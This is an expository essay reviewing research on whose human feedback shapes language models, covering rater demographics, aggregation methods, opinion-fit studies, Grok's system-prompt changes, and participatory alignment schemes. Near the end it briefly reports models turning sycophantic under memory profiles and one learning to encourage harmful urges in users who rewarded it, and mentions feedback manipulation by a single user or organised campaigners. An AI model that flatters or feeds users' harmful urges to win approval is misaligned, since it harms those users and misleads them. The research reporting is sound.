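Conservative participants and Black participants were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings gave less emotionally aware answers. Lenient rating could explain this, but Ali and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose a strict rater approves five answers out of ten and a lenient rater approves the same five plus three borderline ones. Pairing every approved answer with every rejected one for DPO gives 25 pairs for the strict rater and 16 for the lenient one. The model learns to avoid the borderline answers from the strict rater's data and to write them from the lenient rater's. Leniency always moves borderline answers to the approved side, but it does not always reduce the number of pairs. A rater who goes from approving two answers to approving five supplies more pairs.

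On this account, people who are hard to offend will train a more offensive model, even if none of them wants that. This fits the toxicity result, in which men flagged fewer answers as toxic and training on their ratings reduced toxicity less.

The result also depends on the standard used to judge emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini scored every copy by the same standard, and two human experts who checked 50 of the answers agreed with it 85% of the time. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users than its score suggests. Ali and colleagues did not ask the groups to rate the models trained on their own feedback, so a lower score shows only that a copy was further from GPT-4o-mini's standard.

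### How far the result reaches

Agreement within each group was low. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For toxicity, alpha was 0.44 among Black participants, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among women and among men, 0.35 among White participants and 0.33 among conservatives. Women often disagreed with each other about the same answer, so a copy trained on women's ratings learned from an average of many views.

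So it matters whether another sample from the same group would have produced the same model. The study had 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of each quality. The gap between copies trained on White and Black participants' ratings has a p-value of 0.001, but the calculation pools results over seven models that all learned from the same participants. It therefore shows that the gap is consistent across models, not that a different 138 people would have produced it. Training copies on ratings from randomly formed groups would show how much two models differ by chance.

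Other researchers have compared demographic groups with random ones when predicting how people label text, with conflicting results. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that grouping raters by a single trait, such as age, predicted their labels no better than ignoring demographics or grouping them at random. The 2026 paper reaches a different conclusion from the same data on toxic content. Demographic traits probably explain some of how people rate, but most of the disagreement in Ali and colleagues' data was between people in the same group.

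The seven models were also small, and all were "uncensored" versions with few safeguards left. A developer's main model is much less toxic to begin with, so there is less for any group's ratings to change. Participants rated tone and harm, not positions, so the study doesn't estimate how far a model's stance on immigration would move if only conservatives or only liberals trained it.

### What happens to the minority's ratings

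A developer with a mixed group of raters still has to decide what to do when they disagree. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the same toxicity ratings:

| Treatment of differing ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

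Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority vote did. Requiring full agreement was by far the worst method, partly because it discards about 85% of the answers. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about harm, and that developers lose this information when they treat disagreement as noise.

Keeping every rating probably worked better than majority vote mainly because majority vote suits this kind of data badly. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. If one person rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, majority vote records one of the two extremes, while averaging records a 3. This may be why majority vote did little better than using a single rater. With 20 raters per answer, the difference between the methods might be much smaller.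 Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as much training data, but that cannot be the main reason for its advantage, because averaging leaves one rating per answer, just as majority vote does, and worked almost as well.

The benefit is also specific to qualities like toxicity, where nearly everyone wants less and a lone objection may point to a harm that others missed. People disagree about whether to close a border. Keeping every rating on that question would preserve the minority's choices in the data, but the amplification described in the previous section could still remove them from the model's answers.

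Technical choices mattered at least as much as who the raters were. Reducing the five-point scale to two options weakened the effect on toxicity by 0.044, slightly more than the gap between women's and men's ratings. The training algorithm made a larger difference. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 when it used ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness, compared with 0.020 for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the group's average.

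### Which groups trained models resemble

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with different raters, so most studies of such models work backwards from the answers, comparing them with public opinion to find the group whose views they most resemble.

The best-known early example is Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered options, the fit between two sets of answers D₁ and D₂ is

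$$\text{fit}=1-\frac{W(D_1,D_2)}{N-1}$$

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the least shifting needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two options counts the same as moving 20% by one. Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while a model always chooses the first. W is then 1.0 and the fit is 0.67, even though the first option is the group's most common answer.

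The models that had only been pretrained were closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to people who were liberal, wealthy, well educated and not religious. The table compares one model of each kind.

| Group | davinci (pretrained only) | text-davinci-003 (trained with feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
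| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

In this result, the model trained with feedback fits every group in the table worse than the pretrained model does, including liberals. Liberals rank highest because their fit dropped the least. People often cite the result as evidence that feedback made models liberal, which is slightly different from what the figures show. The fit worsened mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which is far more uniform than real Democrats' responses. The preference collapse described in the previous section would produce a similar pattern.

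Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions the model's answers resembled overlapped with OpenAI's young, educated contractors. All nine models also poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, an age group missing from OpenAI's survey of those contractors. But the researchers warn that they cannot trace the model's opinions to its raters, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models or details of the workforce.

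There are other reasons for caution. Few of the surveyed contractors were American, and Pew's surveys cover only the United States, so a model can resemble wealthy American liberals even if none of them rated it. The written examples and instructions may also have mattered as much as the ratings. A feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled the pretrained models, so feedback training does not always cause the shift. All of these models are also long obsolete.

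### What reward models and their data contain

Reward models are one step closer to the raters. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) studied seven open reward models, mostly with data from the third quarter of 2024. She had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared those with people's answers.

The reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and relatively close to people with incomes under $30,000. This is evidence against the idea that human feedback generally pulls models towards educated liberals. The rankings of which groups fitted best were broadly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, though they were much more similar for income (0.91) than for ethnicity (0.30).

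Reward models may inherit this similarity from the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical preference data still differ depending on the underlying language model, and the pretrained models in Santurkar and colleagues' study were also closest to people on lower incomes. The similarity may also be partly an artefact. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the options gives them similar percentages, which best fit the group with the most evenly spread answers, whatever that group's opinions are.

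How well a reward model fitted people overall depended much more on the model than on the group. On a second dataset, the models' fit to all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Describing a group to the reward model rarely improved its fit to that group, and for most models made it worse. The models' stereotypes also varied. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, one model never preferred "unknown", while another usually did. A developer who picks a ready-made reward model therefore also picks its leanings, which the raters' demographics would not reveal.

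Researchers have also audited the preference data itself. In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with one of seven values. Information seeking accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%. Justice and rights were the least common, at 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. It assigned 1.76% of the comparisons, or about 3,000 of 169,000, to justice and rights.

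The proportions were nearly identical in the answers raters chose and the answers they rejected. Wisdom or knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen side and 33.71% of the rejected side, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. These figures are weak evidence about whether the raters' choices expressed particular values, because the method could hardly have detected a difference. The labels mostly follow the subject of the conversation. For example, a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom, and one about buying a slave counts as justice. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are also identical up to the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so in longer conversations it may not have read the part that differed.

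The audit does show that these raters rarely had a chance to judge questions of rights, just as OpenAI's contractors rarely had a chance to judge moral questions. Obi and colleagues also found that the raters chose some answers few people would defend, including one that went along with a request to make society "less beneficial to women".

### Does a group's data make a model resemble the group?

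Feedback from the missing people would not necessarily make a model represent them. Ali and colleagues showed that different groups' ratings produce different models, but not that each model moved towards the group that trained it. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question, using survey answers instead of ratings. They fine-tuned six open models, with roughly 2 to 31 billion weights, on German or Mexican answers to the World Values Survey, then asked the models about four subjects left out of the training: happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people.

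The researchers described an imaginary respondent to the model, such as a married Mexican woman of a certain age and education, and compared its answers with those of real people who fit the description. Their score combines three measures:

$$\text{fidelity}=\left(\text{accuracy}\times\text{adaptability}\times\text{structure}\right)^{1/3}$$

Accuracy measures how close the model's answers are to each group's. Adaptability measures whether the model's answers differ between groups by the right amount, and structure measures whether they differ between the right groups. Fidelity is the cube root of the product of the three, so a model cannot make up for a near-zero score on one with high scores on the others. With accuracy of 0.83, adaptability of 0.50 and structure of 0.06, fidelity is only 0.29.

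Across all the tests, the median accuracy was 0.83, but the median structure was 0.06. A simple rule that gives every group the survey's average answer matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 tests, so high accuracy mostly meant that a model's answers were close to the survey average.

Fine-tuning on a country's answers usually did not help. Training on German answers raised fidelity within Germany in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and training on Mexican answers raised it within Mexico in the same number. When models wrote out their answers, Mexican training moved their average 0.037 closer to the Mexican average on a scale from 0 to 1, but German training moved it 0.087 further from the German average. Adaptability fell by about a third in both countries. Among the exceptions, German training made one Gemma model much more accurate about how happiness varies among Germans.

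The training data probably explains part of this failure. It had one target answer per question for the whole country, so the models could learn what Mexicans say on average but not how they differ from one another. Most RLHF has the same limitation, since it reduces everyone's choices to one score. More detailed data may not be enough to fix this. A small additional test on one model used data matched to subgroups, and structure was still the weakest part of the score.

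These results weaken the case for relying on recruitment alone. They don't contradict Ali and colleagues, because learning how to rate a rude answer is a different task from predicting a survey response. But a developer who adds a thousand Mexican raters would still need to test whether the model's answers had moved closer to those of Mexicans, and which Mexicans they resembled.

### Grok: raters, instructions and an owner

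In all these studies, the people who supplied the data had no control over the company. In the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, Musk's objections counted for far more than anyone's ratings. According to WBUR (2025), a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk disliked the answer and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern Musk has often raised.

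xAI can make such a change overnight because it does not need to retrain the model. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. A system prompt works through the context, like a user's objection, but it reaches everyone at once. In July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, xAI's prompt began telling Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Musk had earlier accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media".

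The New York Times measured the effect with 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, reporters asked Grok the questions under each of xAI's past system prompts. One was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok said it could not answer without neutral statistics. Under the 6 July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it named the left.

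By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData. So the instructions shifted Grok a long way without giving Musk full control of the direction. In experiments by Liscio and colleagues, written instructions also often failed to override a model's baseline leaning.

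Reusing old prompts separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of training fairly well, although xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The reporters also put the same questions to a version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the slant in the public chatbot therefore seems to have come from its prompt rather than from the people who rated its answers.

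xAI did try to influence those people as well. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, summarises a Business Insider investigation into the instructions for Grok's "AI tutors", the workers who review its answers. The instructions told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". They also said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and that it should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Someone still has to decide which debates those are.

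How much the tutors changed Grok is unknown. The business version's neutral answers suggest that the tutors had not given the model a strong slant to the right, but they could still have moved it from a position further to the left. Only a comparison with a copy trained without their feedback would settle that. In September 2025, xAI laid off close to 500 tutors, about a third of its annotation team, to focus on specialists, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). No published test shows whether having fewer people give feedback affected Grok's opinions.

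Grok may also pick up Musk's views from sources other than prompts and ratings. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that Grok 4 often looked up his positions before it replied, for instance when asked whether people should colonise Mars. Snoswell suggests that training on posts from X, Musk's social network, might explain this.

The public could follow much of this because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and the company could undo a change within days. After Grok praised Adolf Hitler in early July, xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect. Influence through ratings is harder to notice and reverse, and it does not require owning the company. *LLM Hypnosis* shows that a single user's ratings can affect a model that everyone shares.

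## Ways to widen or balance the feedback

A developer who wants more people to shape a model can start by changing who rates its responses. The developer can also change how it combines their judgments, who writes the principles the model learns from, and how many models it offers.

### Recruiting different raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. They collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered some conversations towards personal values or local controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good.

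The researchers used the scores to test what happens when a few people choose for everyone. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited others badly, and groups of men tended to make worse choices for everyone else. In the American sample, groups of 100 White participants picked models with better average ratings than representative groups of 100 did. A developer who checked only the average would therefore have preferred the less diverse panel, even though non-White participants were worse off with the models it picked.

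No model was participants' first choice most of the time. Even the most popular one in the American sample was chosen first only 45% of the time, against at most three others. PRISM's sample is also limited, since everyone in it spoke English and did paid online work, and it skews White, Western and educated. The experiment compared finished models, so it doesn't show what training on each group's feedback would do.

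A varied group of raters also needs varied answers to choose from. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one rater would like a reply that draws on religious faith while another would like a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the first rater can only express a preference about wording.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that a set of model answers usually leaves out values that many people prefer. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking about hand-picked answers to everyday prompts. The answers differed along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression"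 values, which stress personal autonomy. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four ordinary answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the choice of words more random didn't reliably help, because different words often expressed the same values.

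They propose having one model write four answers together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". Those figures then rose to 60% and 53%. To test the effect on training, the researchers took PRISM's prompts and had a GPT-4o judge always choose the answer closest to a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers, even those from PRISM's 21 models, barely moved towards that value. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. The judge stood in for human raters and also scored the results, so the test measures which preferences a model can learn from the data, not which ones real people would express.

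Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. If any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 and everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the dataset is equivalent to about 32,000 independent ratings, while 40 raters could supply at most 400, no matter how many comparisons they made. However, the range of answers still depends on a model, and raters cannot choose a position that it leaves out. Letting them write their own answers would partly solve this.

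### Combining judgments that conflict

If a developer can't recruit a balanced pool, it can give some raters more weight. Suppose half the public lives in the countryside, but only 100 of a developer's 1,000 raters do. Each rural rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each urban rater 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. This restores the balance but makes the result less precise:

$$n_{eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times0.56^2+100\times5^2}\approx 360$$

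After weighting, the 1,000 raters give results about as precise as 360 equally weighted raters would. Weighting also works only if the 100 rural raters resemble rural people who would never sign up for such work, and it cannot correct for a group with no raters at all. Even perfect weights only reproduce the public's split of opinion, and training can then exaggerate the majority's share.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose protecting whichever group the model serves worst. Their method first sorts raters into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats. The language model then trains towards this goal:

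$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

Here r_u is the reward model for group u. At each step, the procedure finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

This differs from maximising the average. For example, suppose 80% of users want a pause in immigration and 20% oppose one, and the model must pick one of two answers to give everyone.

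| Answer | Majority's score (80%) | Minority's score (20%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a pause | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Sets out both sides | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The average rule picks the first answer. The worst-group rule picks the second, and would still do so if the minority were 1% of users. Ignoring group size is the worst-group rule's attraction but also the main objection to it, because a tiny group that dislikes everything could determine what everyone else gets.

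The worst-group rule also has a technical problem, because comparisons show only how much better a group likes one answer than another, not how satisfied it is overall. If we add 6 to both of the minority's scores, they become 7 and 12, and the reward model predicts the same choices as before. But the worst-off score is now 7 for the first answer and 6 for the second, so the worst-group rule switches to the first. The average rule doesn't switch, because the added points raise both answers' averages equally. Someone therefore has to decide how to compare satisfaction between groups, since the comparisons don't provide that information.

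In the researchers' experiments, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences. A single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger. With that ten-to-one split, the minority preferred the trained model to the original 45% of the time, compared with 60% when training used the worst-group rule. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points because there were only 50 test prompts, but the minority also did better under the worst-group rule on two other datasets.

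Another option is to preserve disagreement, which reduced toxicity more than majority voting did in Ali and colleagues' experiments. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rate and write criteria for good answers to nearly 1,000 contested prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless asked, while another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

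Both versions matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers on about three quarters of pairs, but they matched individual choices only a little over 60% of the time. Dropping the minority's criteria didn't reduce agreement with the overall ranking, because that ranking is an average and also mostly reflects the majority. Outsiders can use the full version to see what the developer dropped, but a model that answers the question about Senegal must still either mention religion or leave it out.

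### Simulated raters

If few members of a group are available, a developer might ask a language model to rate answers as that group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* by having 23 open-weight models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They had 43,402 judgments from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education. For each text, they compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings in each group. Their score works like Santurkar and colleagues' measure of fit, with 1 for a perfect match.

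When given no description of a rater, the models best matched White, college-educated people. The gap in fit between White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for models with only pretraining and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. The models matched men and women about equally well.

Describing the rater to an instruction-trained model had little effect on average, because it moved the model's ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness, where describing two traits at once made it worse. Larger models had the same problem. Models with only pretraining did not show this asymmetry, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training causes it.

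Telling a model to answer as a member of a group can give a misleading picture of that group's views, as happened with a Reddit comment that angrily attacked politicians who restrict women's choices. Of the four women who rated it, two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the most offensive rating. When told to answer as a woman, a large Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Its fit to the women's ratings barely rose, from 0.64 to 0.67, while telling it to answer as a man raised its fit to the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. Four people per group is too few to prove anything about one comment, but the model strongly favored one answer where the women had disagreed.

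Simulated raters therefore seem least reliable for the groups where developers most need them. Developers could still use them to find prompts that people are likely to disagree about, and then ask real people about those prompts.

### Public input into written principles

Written principles let people argue about a general rule instead of spreading their influence over thousands of small choices, as ratings do. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. The researchers also excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

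Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and proposing new ones. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they judged irrelevant, 275 statements remained. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement s by multiplying its estimated support in the groups:

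$$GAC(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller has 83% support overall, but scores 0.57. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64 and ranks higher. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at about 0.72.

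They then trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less social bias on nine dimensions and did as well as the other on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out.

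*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. A statement needed at least 72% estimated support in both groups to pass, so a simple majority was not enough. But this threshold did not protect minorities too small or scattered to form a voting group of their own. The rule also removes the principles people disagree about most, so it can produce a principle that the AI should be honest, but probably not one about how much weight national identity deserves in an answer on immigration.

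For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead had the participants whose criteria went into CoVal rank four answers to each prompt and explain their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because the reasoning model had itself learned from human preferences. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

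Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more content tailored to particular people or groups, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of mass political targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI never asked participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

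Both projects also had to decide whom to ask. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) considers three candidates: users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Users' conversations show how people use a chatbot, but not why they use it or what happens afterwards. Researchers can ask about that in studies, but they typically pay participants up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is unclear how the pay affects who takes part. The choice matters because these groups want different things. Dai cites polling in which Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Anthropic's survey left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's left out people who could not read English, although both groups may be affected by the results.

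### Several models, or one for each user

If no single model can satisfy a majority, a developer might combine several. For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) contacted 236 researchers, received 61 small models from contributors, and combined up to 32 of the models in 14 ways. Some methods send each question to one model, some have the models exchange and revise answers, and others merge their weights.

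The best combinations of contributed models beat large single models by up to 15.42% across 15 tasks, and were particularly strong at representing different cultures and values. Like the contributed models, the comparison models dated mostly from 2024. Contributors can also withdraw their model later, which is hard to do with a rater's judgment once a model has learned from it.

To take part, a community must be able to train a language model, and all the contributors were academics. The researchers also kept only the 32 models that scored best on a mixture of tasks, so a community whose model did poorly could be left out. The methods that worked best all trained the contributed models further, mostly on one another's answers or judgments. Sending each question to a single model would keep a community's voice most distinct, but this often worked less well as the number of models grew, because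 choosing the right one became harder. Combining models therefore still requires deciding how to combine conflicting judgments.

A personal model goes further by fitting each user separately. In Blair and colleagues' study, people meant such different things by "respect" that pooling their labels failed, which is a good reason to let a model learn what each person means. But a model trained on a person's approval may learn to agree with them. Memory profiles made several models more sycophantic in Jain and colleagues' tests, and in Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model learned to encourage harmful urges only in users who rewarded it for doing so. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, for example when they want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence of harm.

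The danger depends on what the developer personalises. Adapting the language, tone or length of an answer carries little risk. A user may also reasonably ask for career advice that puts family first. But if one user reads that immigration overwhelms clinics and another reads that immigrants staff them, each gets only half of the evidence, chosen to please them. A developer could test for this by asking the same question under profiles of users with opposing views and checking whether the facts and counterarguments stay the same. The developer could also let users state their values in settings they can read and edit, instead of inferring those values from the answers they give a thumbs-up.

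### Experts and the public

Critics often underrate the case for leaving these decisions to a small expert group. A few people who work together can apply a principle consistently across thousands of cases and notice when two principles conflict. If they publish their names and reasons, outsiders know who is responsible for a bad decision, whereas nobody can hold 10,000 anonymous raters to account.

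Experts may also know about harms that aren't visible in a single conversation. OpenAI's participants judged one prompt at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if millions of people used a chatbot for targeted political persuasion. Some expert testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update that the users in its trial missed.

A small group is also harder for an organised campaign to join. If 1,000 raters are evenly split on a question, and 100 campaigners sign up and all choose the same side, that side wins 600 of 1,100 choices, or 55%. At a KL penalty strength of 0.1, training to the optimum would make an evenly balanced model take the campaigners' side 86% of the time. A fixed panel keeps such campaigners out, but it does not protect against pressure from inside the company, as Musk's influence over Grok showed.

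But expertise doesn't settle contested values. Although an expert may be able to estimate how many people a targeted political message would mislead, knowing more about language models doesn't give anyone a better claim to decide whether preventing that justifies restricting what everyone else can write. Experts also have leanings. Dai reports that AI experts, like Claude users, are much more positive about AI than the American public. Experts may agree with each other only because they have similar backgrounds, as could be true of InstructGPT's contractors.

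The two kinds of judgment can be partly separated. Experts could describe the likely consequences of each option, and a representative group could then deliberate over which downsides to accept. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content would be a good test case. Participants who had supported allowing it could read the company's evidence on mass persuasion and vote again. If they still supported allowing it, the company could overrule them, but it would have to explain publicly why its view of the trade-off should prevail.
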